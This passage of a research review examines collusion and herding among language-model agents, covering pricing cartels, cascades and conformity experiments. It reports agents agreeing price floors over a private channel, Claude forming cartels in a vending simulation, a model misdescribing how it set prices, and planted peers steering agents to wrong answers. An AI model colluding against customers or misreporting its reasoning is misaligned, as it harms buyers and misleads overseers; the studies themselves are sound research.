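A cartel of two sellers needs a discount factor δ of at least 1/2, a cartel of three needs 2/3 and a cartel of eight needs 7/8. Larger cartels are more fragile because each member has a smaller share to lose, while the gain from cheating stays the same. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the market continues for another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), so the members of a cartel of eight must expect the market to last at least eight rounds.

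Slow detection makes a cartel harder to sustain. If a seller who cheats captures the whole market for *k* rounds before the price war starts, the condition becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers, taking two rounds to react instead of one raises the minimum discount factor from about 0.67 to about 0.82.

The argument also works only if the future is open-ended. Suppose everyone knows that round 10 is the last. Nobody can punish a cut in round 10, so all the sellers undercut and the price falls to cost. This will happen whatever they do in round 9, so they cannot use round 10 to punish a cut in round 9, and they undercut in that round too. The same reasoning applies back to round 1, so perfectly rational sellers would compete from the start, however patient they are.

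Sellers can collude without talking to one another. Talking helps them choose a price, but a promise to keep to it does little without the threat of punishment.

### Pricing programs that learned by trial and error

The best-known evidence that software can collude predates language-model agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it updates the table with the result. In the study, two programs each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices, which gave them 225 possible situations. They could not communicate and started with no knowledge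 of the market.

Their products differed slightly, so a dearer seller kept some customers and the competitive price was somewhat above cost. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

where π is the average profit, π<sub>N</sub> the profit under competition and π<sub>M</sub> the profit under monopoly. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, and by then the gain was 85 per cent. With three sellers it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

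High profits alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, learned to set roughly competitive prices. The programs with memory therefore appeared to keep prices high by the same process as a human cartel, punishing price cuts.

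Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs of programs and found the same reaction to a price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its rival usually dropped its price too. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. The programs also had no general strategy for colluding. Matching programs from different training runs lowered a price index, on which 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, from 0.67 to 0.13.

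They also calculated each program's most profitable way of cheating over many rounds, which would have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs' reactions deterred the obvious one-round cut, but neither program ever used the more profitable multi-round plan. Calvano and colleagues had argued that a purely mechanical return to the old price could not easily explain why both programs cut further after a small cut. However, a fixed route back that happens to pass through low prices would produce the same pattern. The high prices are well established, but it now looks doubtful that the programs sustain them the way a cartel does.

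### Sellers that run on language models

A language-model agent does not need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents saw each other's past prices and could leave notes for themselves, but could not exchange messages.

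Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, with 21 runs of each. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to nearly monopoly profits. The other prompt, which pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales, led to markedly lower prices. The agents could already state this fact when asked, so the reminder changed their emphasis rather than their knowledge. A later version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

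To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then set prices higher by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Text about price wars therefore affects what the agents charge, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their original plans mentioned a price war. Agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which Fish and colleagues took as consistent with punishment.

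But a seller with no interest in punishing a rival would also lower its price after the rival's cut. In this market, a seller that cares only about today's profit lowers its own price by roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the rival's cut, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found the same statistical pattern in an agent instructed to consider only the current round.

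They therefore used a stricter test, in which they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. Of nine models that they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report a stronger result for the same model, perhaps because their runs were longer.

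The agents' written reasoning is not enough to establish whether they are colluding. Some of the other models in Tran and Yu's experiments also wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate but misdescribed how it arrived at its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level.

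### What happens when sellers can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Both the outcome and the negotiations match those of an ordinary cartel.

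When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too. A public board does let a cartel detect cheating, since every seller can see a price cut at once. But if the products are identical, competition also leads to identical prices, at or just above the wholesale price of 10. Equal prices are evidence of collusion only if they are also high, and Anthropic does not report how high they were or what happened when a seller undercut the others.

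Agents' readiness to form cartels may come partly from training. Claude, Anthropic's model, formed "illegal cartels" in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending businesses. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. Without that training, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped forming cartels. This suggests that market incentives, which cartel theory uses to explain collusion, are only part of the explanation for agents.

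Huang and colleagues tested for tacit collusion with three sellers of the same product, which cost 10. In each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price made the sale, and sellers that tied shared the profit. The researchers ran the market five times under each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Runs counted as collusion |
|---|---|
| Rules and the goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
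| The same advice, plus a patient, long-term persona | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the persona matters, but the samples are too small to show this. If the advice and the persona had the same effect, all three collusive runs would fall under the same prompt about one time in six. No collusion followed the advice to think long-term, which is also odd because such advice should help a cartel.

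A run counted as collusion if prices showed an upward trend or if the selling price stayed at 15 or more. A price of 15 is well above cost, so it reasonably suggests that competition has weakened. But this rule would exclude sellers that held their price at 14 for all ten rounds, despite a markup of 40 per cent, and could include sellers whose prices rose gradually from 10 to 12.

The ten-round limit also makes it hard to tell why prices stayed high. If the sellers knew when the game would end, cartel theory predicts competition from the start, so something other than a rational fear of punishment must have kept prices high. If they did not know, the threat of a price war could have kept prices high. An experimenter could compare games with known and random endings, and check whether sellers undercut each other in the final round.

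Huang and colleagues' formal definition of collusion does require punishment, meaning that the other sellers' responses must make it unprofitable to deviate. Their measure uses only prices, so it cannot show whether this condition holds. Calling the collusion "tacit" is also questionable. Although the prompts never suggested coordination, each seller could broadcast a message to the others in every round, so they could have agreed openly.

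### An alliance in a computing queue

Huang and colleagues also looked for agents that cooperate at another agent's expense. Three agents, A, B and C, needed the same processor for a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent had $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price. It received $500 for completing that stage, but the second stage cost $600 at the high price. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue, but doing so sent it to the back.

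The queue started in the order A, B, C. In four of six runs, A moved C ahead of B after finishing its first stage. A never used the option to help B. Its stated reasons included "Creating an ally". C moved A forward in four runs and B in the other two. When the favours were free, the processor tended to serve the agents in the order A, C, A, C. This used up all 20 cheap hours and left B unable to complete its job.

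The rules of the game explain much of this behaviour, though it resembles a clique shutting out an outsider. B was already next in line, so moving C was the only favour that would change anything, as A noted in its reasoning. Without any favours, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours. The two cheap hours left would have been too few for a second stage, so no agent would have finished. The alliance was unfair to B, but it allowed two jobs to be completed.

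When each favour cost $80, the alliance broke down early. C still helped A to finish, but then the last-round problem arose again, and A did not pay to help C because it had nothing more to gain from C.

### Colluding or thinking alike

Copies of one model can settle on the same price through correlated behaviour, without influencing one another. Similarly, two shopkeepers who learned from the same textbook to charge double the wholesale price will charge the same, even if they have never heard of each other.

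Tran and Yu trained two versions of a small model to set prices. The first practised against a rival that always copied its last price, and learned that cutting prices did not pay. The second practised against a rival that often undercut it, and learned to match the cuts. They then paired each version with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their sales records would look the same. But when Tran and Yu forced one seller in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other seller in the first pair did not respond, so the cut was profitable, while the one in the second pair matched the cut and made it unprofitable. This matching appeared in only four of nine training runs and did not deter cuts of up to 5 per cent.

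A forced price cut is therefore the most direct test, and other changes to the market can help. Real enforcement and a shared pricing rule should respond differently:

| Change to the market | Sellers enforce a high price | Copies follow the same pricing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals cut too, and the cut loses money | Rivals barely react, and the cut pays |
| Tell sellers that only the current round counts | Prices fall | Prices may stay high |
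| Multiply all costs and prices by ten | Prices rise tenfold | A rule such as "cost plus 0.5" now gives a relatively low price |
| Replace one copy with a different model | Prices stay high if the new model also punishes | Prices diverge unless the new model has the same rule |

Tran and Yu point out that their one-round price cut would miss a seller that punishes only repeated cheating. The test also requires copying the market, which an experimenter can easily do with simulated agents but not with a human cartel.

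Mixing different sellers is easier to do in a real market, but the results are harder to interpret. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and set their patience by telling them how far ahead to look. Two patient sellers kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two impatient ones competed. When a patient seller was paired with an impatient one, the markup was only 10 per cent. When one seller could see less of the market's price history than the other, it was 7 per cent. Cartel theory predicts both declines, because an impatient seller has more reason to cheat and a poorly informed one cannot reliably detect cheating.

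Giving sellers different instructions also makes their reasoning less similar, so these declines do not prove that the matching pairs were enforcing a cartel. Differences between models had less effect. A large and a small model, both based on DeepSeek-R1, kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the larger leading and the smaller following. The two sellers were therefore probably responding to each other and not just making the same calculation, although their common base may have given them many of the same habits. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the sellers used different pricing agents.

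In a rough comparison, agents and people are both less likely to collude in larger groups, which is a partial condition match. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Calvano and colleagues cite a review of early laboratory studies in which people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, though some later groups of three or four colluded more successfully. The increase in the agents' markup from two sellers to three does not fit this pattern, but part of it may come from the benchmark, since the competitive price normally falls as sellers are added. A proper test would need a human baseline from the same market.

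### Why the law asks for an agreement

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to fix prices, but not high prices as such. Two petrol stations on the same road can watch each other's signs and charge the same high price for years without breaking the law, but a phone call to fix that price would be illegal. One practical reason is that a court can order firms not to make agreements but can hardly order them to ignore their rivals' prices.

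The legal test therefore differs from the economic one. Proof that an agent punishes price cuts would show collusion in the economist's sense, but not the agreement that the law requires. Anthropic's sellers with a private channel made something very like an agreement, though nobody has shown that they would have enforced it. Tran and Yu note that the law targets agreements between people, so it is unclear whether even this deal between programs would count as one between the firms that use them.

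Fish and colleagues describe how honest merchants could end up overcharging customers without ever contacting one another. Each merchant separately asks a language model to maximise profit, and might even ask it first whether it would collude. ChatGPT answered that it would not when the researchers asked it. Regulators may still not accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

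Keppo and colleagues argue that the process inside the agents matters less than this debate suggests. High prices harm customers whatever causes them, and nobody can observe what human executives are thinking either, so the authorities act on what firms do. An authority can also target a practice that makes collusion easier. They cite the Justice Department's case over information sharing between competitors, brought against RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software.

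This is a good argument for monitoring prices, but choosing a remedy still requires knowing the cause. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban on collusion did not reliably stop pairs of agents from dividing up markets, while enforced penalties greatly reduced it. Penalties give a seller a reason to change its prices whether or not it has colluded with anyone. Measures that work by breaking up an agreement, such as rewarding the first member to confess, cannot help when two copies of a model have made the same calculation without agreeing to anything.

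## Herding and conformity

Agents that agree on a wrong answer may have influenced one another, or they may reason in similar ways. Even if they did influence one another, "herding" can refer to at least three different processes.

| Process | Why people follow others | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Earlier choices are evidence, and outweigh a person's own | Sharing the evidence behind the choices |
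| Social pressure | Open disagreement is uncomfortable | Answering in private |
| Popularity feedback | Popular options get more attention and seem better | Giving every option equal prominence |

Hiding everyone else's choices would stop all three, so an experiment that does only this can detect herding but cannot identify its cause.

### How a cascade starts

The theory of information cascades dates from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published one version and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch another. Suppose one of two restaurants is better, and at first either is equally likely to be the one. People choose between them in turn. Each person has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see the earlier choices but not the tips behind them.

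The first person follows her tip. If the second person's tip agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out, and in this version he goes with his own. The first two choices therefore reveal both tips. If both people chose A, the third person knows of two tips for A. A tip for B would cancel only one of them, so A would still have a 70 per cent chance of being better. She therefore chooses A whatever her own tip is. The fourth person learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position she was in, and he and everyone after him choose A too.

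The first two tips are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they differ, and the third person starts afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the worse restaurant is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5 per cent

By the time ten people have chosen, a cascade has begun in almost 99 per cent of cases. If 25 people with the same kind of tips voted by secret ballot instead, the majority would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of cascades that are wrong also depends on the rule for ties. If the second person tosses a coin when the tips cancel out, about 25 per cent are wrong, because others can then infer his tip less reliably from his choice.

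*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general condition. Let *b* be the probability that A is better, judging only by the earlier choices, and let *q* be the accuracy of a tip. A person's choice reveals her tip only while 1 − *q* ≤ *b* ≤ *q*. If *q* is 0.7, then after two choices of A, *b* is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. This is above *q*, so the group stops learning. A hundred people eating at A are then no better evidence than the first two. This also makes a cascade fragile. A published review favouring B that is right 90 per cent of the time would overturn it.

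This account assumes that everyone is rational and nobody wants approval. Real people follow others somewhat less than it predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many such experiments, which found that people followed their own information more often than was good for them.

### Agents with private evidence

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, by giving each one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. In an investment task, clues and advisers were right 70 per cent of the time. When the combined evidence gave one option a 70 per cent chance of being right, as when two advisers agreed and the private clue contradicted them, the models chose that option in 85 per cent of trials. When the evidence was stronger, they always chose the more likely option.

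The study also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the weight that probability theory prescribes. In the investment task and a medical one, the models gave too little weight to every source. In a legal task, where clues and advisers were right only 55 per cent of the time, the weight on advisers rose above 1.55 while the weight on the private clue was 0.81. The paper calls this "normative-like", meaning that it resembles a wish to fit in, and attributes it to uncertainty. But each level of uncertainty was tested with a different story, so the legal setting could be responsible. The models may have treated experienced lawyers as more reliable than the stated 55 per cent.

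Because the advisers' decisions were scripted, the experiment tests only one step of a cascade. It cannot show how often a group of agents would start a wrong cascade.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran classic experiments on herding among investors. Their agents relied on private information more than people do, and so herded less. The agents did herd when following the others was the best choice and Hansen and Lee had explicitly guided them towards making a profit. The experiments are good evidence about cascades in particular, since the agents had private information to ignore. They suggest that agents are less prone to cascades than people are, at least when the prompt sets out the private evidence clearly.

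Some other research uses the term "information cascade" more loosely. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for the spread of a post through a social network, where each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have shared the post. No agent has private evidence to set aside, so this kind of cascade can occur without the kind in the 1992 theory.

### Asch's lines and their substitutes

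The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Each person answered after several others who were working for Asch, and on most trials these others all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged alone almost never made a mistake, but people in the group gave the wrong answer on about a third of those trials. They did so much less often when they wrote their answers privately, which is strong evidence of social pressure.

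*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people assume that the others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, they want to be accepted or to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. Information cascades rely only on informational conformity. Asch's experiment is famous because participants conformed even though the right answer was so obvious that the others' answers should have carried little information.

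Asch's line-judgment experiment is hard to reproduce with a language model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that Asch relied on human eyesight. A model that reads lines drawn as rows of equals signs may be unsure of the answer before it sees anyone else's, so researchers have to measure how well it does alone.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced the lines in Asch's experiment with missing words. They asked six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to complete ten sentences, 100 times each. They then offered pairs of words as multiple-choice options, with and without a report that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants, all invented, had chosen the word that the model picked less often alone.

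With ten of them, the models chose the reported word more often by the following amounts, where the alternative was the model's own favourite:

| Word the participants chose | Increase |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often gave by itself | 49 percentage points |
| A word it never gave, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
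| A word it never gave, far in meaning | 0 points |

The models never conformed to the words that were far in meaning, which are the best equivalent of Asch's wrong lines. They conformed when several answers were defensible, and in that case a report that ten others chose "relentless" is a reason to choose it. This looks more like informational than normative conformity. The models also had no one to please, since each trial was a new conversation and no other participant would react to the answer. However, a sycophantic model might agree even without an audience. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use "informational" and "normative" only as labels for their questions, and do not claim that models feel social pressure.

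The effect grew as the number of participants rose to five, then levelled off. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but conformity in Asch's experiments on people also levelled off, at about three or four opponents. The conditions that produce the two effects therefore partly match, though any effect with a natural ceiling would level off, whatever its cause.

Models can also abandon answers that are objectively right. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a decision after reading the opinions of five others. They secretly told anywhere from none to all five of the others to argue for a wrong answer. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B. Most withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three. When all five argued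 for the wrong answer, Gemma's accuracy fell below 10 per cent.

Unlike Asch's helpers, who only named a line, these peers gave reasons. The reasons mattered, because a single opponent did more damage with a longer argument, and more capable models made more effective opponents. The deciding agent was also instructed to take its peers' opinions into account. Ko and colleagues therefore show that a misleading majority can override an agent's judgement, but not whether the number of peers or their arguments had more influence. Varying the number of peers who give an answer without reasons would help to separate the two effects.

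### Majorities that form by themselves

All these experiments used a scripted majority. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), the agents formed their own majority. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Each simulation began with copies of one model, half supporting the letter *k* and half the letter *z*. The letters had no meaning. At each step the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of "all your friends" with the letter each one supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agent did not see its own current choice and had no memory of earlier steps. The simulation ended when all the agents agreed or each had chosen about ten times.

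De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by *m*, the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support *k*, *m* is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses *k* approximately follows

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what they call the majority force. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random. With β = 1 and 30 supporters out of 50, it chooses *k* about 60 per cent of the time, much as if it had copied a friend picked at random. With β = 3 it chooses *k* 77 per cent of the time, so it exaggerates the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another.

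A group stays divided if β is below 1, while above 1 one side gains a lasting lead. Full agreement within a reasonable time requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. The estimate was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest of the ten models, was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. It dates from June 2024, so these estimates are weak evidence about current models. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, which suggests that the limits are higher today.

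De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain informal groups of only about 150 to 300. Dunbar's number is not a human baseline here, because it concerns personal relationships and nobody gave people the same task. A thousand people given a printed list of everyone's votes could probably also agree on a letter. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show only "a basic ingredient", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

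To check whether the agents were just counting letters, the researchers asked the models for the most frequent letter in a list, without mentioning friends. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed the majority, did well, and the researchers conclude that the social wording matters. The test does rule out poor counting as the reason the weaker models failed to follow the majority. But the stronger models may still have followed it for a non-social reason, since the prompt gave them only the list of letters to base a choice on.

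Each choice changed the majority that the next agent saw, so the experiment shows feedback from popularity in a very pure form. It cannot show an information cascade or a person giving way under pressure, because no agent had private evidence and neither letter was right. Agreeing on a letter was harmless, and agreement on an arbitrary choice is often useful, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road.

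### When the group works against its own preference

A later study comes closer to a pathology. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and tested nine models. Agents now had preferences, which the researchers added to the formula as a bias *h*:

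*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

When β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the opinion it favours 69 per cent of the time, so the group drifts towards that opinion. But if all the others hold the opposite opinion, the agent chooses its favourite only 4 per cent of the time. A group that starts with everyone holding the less favoured opinion will settle with about 94 per cent of its members still holding it. At this value of β, a group can get trapped in this way only if *h*, the strength of the preference, is below about 0.27.

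The simulations confirmed this. Fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B that began evenly divided moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 began with "biological sex classification", virtually every run ended there. When the choice was between two kinds of energy, the group always returned to renewables. Gemma groups could get trapped on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for the ChatGPT model.

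Temporary pressure can have the same effect. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. They warn that small numbers of hostile agents could do this, but 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50. They also define "misalignment" as departure from the opinion the group reaches from an even start, which need not be the right one. The study establishes that early or temporary majorities can persist after their cause is gone, but not whether agents would still follow the majority when they have good evidence against it.

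### Music Lab with agents

Music Lab (2006) was an unusually good experiment on popularity feedback among people. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited people to a website where they could hear and download 48 unfamiliar songs, and divided them among separate copies of the site, called worlds. In one world, participants could not see what others had chosen. In the other eight, they saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts made success more unequal, and different songs became hits in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. The effect was stronger in a second experiment that listed songs in order of popularity.

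Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 13 models and 168,480 agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and presented only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short biography with favourite genres, picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, agents in one world of 1,440 saw no counts, those in eight worlds of 720 saw counts beside titles in random order, and those in eight more saw the titles listed by popularity.

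To measure how far the counts shifted the results, Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of market shares:

*D* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *q<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is its share when they do not. If two songs would split the recommendations equally without the counts, an 80–20 split with them gives a divergence of 0.19 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab participants when songs were listed in random order and about four times when they were listed by popularity.

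The average hides large differences. Models that reason in writing before they answer, such as GPT-5, were much less affected than the others, and GPT-5 was close to people when songs were in popularity order. More capable models generally diverged less. Other measures even reverse the comparison with people for the reasoning models:

| Measure | Order of songs | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
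|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between popularity and independent appeal | Random | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| | By popularity | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the first 30 choosers and later ones | Random | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | By popularity | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Increase in inequality between songs (0 to 1 scale) | Random | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| | By popularity | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

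When the site listed songs by popularity, the reasoning models' hits reflected independent appeal better than people's did, and inequality rose less.

The correlation with the first 30 choosers also needs careful interpretation, because copies of a model may like the same titles from the start. Their independent choices were already more concentrated than people's, so early and late agents would agree to some extent without any influence. Influence is clearest where early choices predicted success much better than independent appeal did. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, with songs in popularity order, success had a correlation of 0.998 with early choices and 0.118 with independent appeal, so the first few agents almost decided the result.

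People's mistakes tended to fade. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the correlation rose from the first half to the second in 15 of 16 worlds, on average from 0.63 to 0.77 with random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 with popularity order. Among agents, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change with popularity order was close to zero. Models whose hits already matched the independent ranking had little left to correct, but this cannot explain why the weaker models didn't improve consistently. Agents might also have corrected their mistakes in a longer run.

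The comparison with people is only approximate. People listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while agents read lyrics and had to pick four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12, the effects of popularity shrank, so the four-song limit had caused part of them. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, so some of their response to the popularity list was a response to position. Most models did not show this preference.

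Even so, this is the best evidence of herding among agents so far. The agents created the counts themselves, and the parallel worlds show how differently the same group could have turned out. Listing songs by popularity made the outcome less predictable both for people and for 12 of the 13 models, so this is a condition match. The process match is less certain. Popular songs could do better because more agents read their lyrics or because agents judged the same lyrics more favourably, and the counts were visible at both stages. Showing the counts at only one stage would help distinguish these explanations. Neither is quite an information cascade, because no agent received evidence about a right answer. Nobody was present to exert social pressure either.

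### Two majority experiments re-examined

Huang and colleagues' taxonomy defines "majority sway bias" as an agent giving the majority more weight than its own evidence justifies. They tested for it in two settings and got very different results.

The first was a newsroom given a false story. Seven agents searched popular outlets, where the story had many views and apparently authoritative sources. Three agents checked specialist sources, which contained the correction. All ten exchanged messages for five rounds, and a summary agent then decided whether the story was true. It wrongly judged the story true in six of ten runs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it conformed to a false majority.

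Their own table of results does not support this explanation. It gives the share of agents that called the story true or fake in each run, which can be compared with the verdict:

| Leading answer among the agents | Wrong verdict ("true") | Right verdict ("fake") |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 2 runs | 1 run |
| "Fake" | 4 runs | 2 runs |
| Tie | 0 runs | 1 run |

In four of the six failures, the agents' leading answer was right, with an outright majority in three and a lead of 50 per cent to 40 in the fourth. The summary agent accepted the story in two-thirds of the runs, whichever answer was ahead. If it had followed the leading answer, it would have been wrong in three runs instead of six, leaving the tie aside. According to the written analysis, the agents converged on "true" in every run except one, but the table shows "fake" ahead in six.

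Something else must have misled the summary agent, at least in those four runs. The sources' apparent authority and popularity are obvious candidates, because the agents that searched popular outlets based their confidence on them. That would be a failure to weigh sources, which a single agent could also make. All ten runs used the same seven-to-three split and the same popularity signals, so the experiment cannot test this explanation either.

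The second experiment, about a faulty smartphone, was better designed. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor down to prevent overheating. Engineers had found the real cause, a software fault, and wanted to release a patch. A moderator heard both sides for five rounds and decided. Huang and colleagues varied which side had the seven-to-three majority and the moderator's initial view, and ran each combination four times.

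| Majority | Moderator's starting view | Chose to slow the processor (wrong) | Chose the patch (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Slow the processor | 2 | 2 |
| Analysts | Release the patch | 4 | 0 |
| Engineers | Slow the processor | 1 | 3 |
| Engineers | Release the patch | 0 | 4 |

The final decision agreed with the majority in 13 of 16 runs. The moderator made the wrong choice in six of the eight runs with more analysts than engineers, but in one of the eight with more engineers. If the majority made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 25, so the group's composition probably affected the decision.

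But the majority was right in half of the conditions, so only the eight runs with more analysts could show harmful conformity. Even in those, the moderator may have responded to the amount of argument, since it had no diagnostic data of its own and received seven messages for one remedy and three for the other in each round. Leaning towards the better-supported side is reasonable unless the seven analysts are repeating the same customer reviews instead of providing independent evidence.

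Neither experiment tested what the agent would have decided on the same evidence without a majority, a comparison that the definition of majority sway bias requires. To make that comparison, a moderator could first decide after reading one report from each side, containing everything that side knows. The experimenter could then add agents that endorse a report without contributing new facts. If the decision shifted towards the side with more endorsements, the shift would be due to the number of endorsements alone.

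## Groupthink, deference and unshared knowledge

Herding can happen among strangers, such as diners who pick the same restaurant one after another. In Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, bad decisions come partly from the bond between people who know and value one another. Calling an agent group's mistake "groupthink" is therefore a stronger claim than calling it herding, and a risky one, because psychologists have never agreed that the theory is right about people.

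### Janis's theory

Janis developed the theory in the early 1970s from American policy decisions. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes how he contrasted four fiascoes, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, present the result as a chain of causes:

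1. Conditions: the group is cohesive, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. Other conditions make groupthink more likely. The group may be cut off from outsiders, have a leader who pushes one option, lack a methodical way of deciding, or consist of people with the same background and ideology. Stress and recent failures add to the danger.
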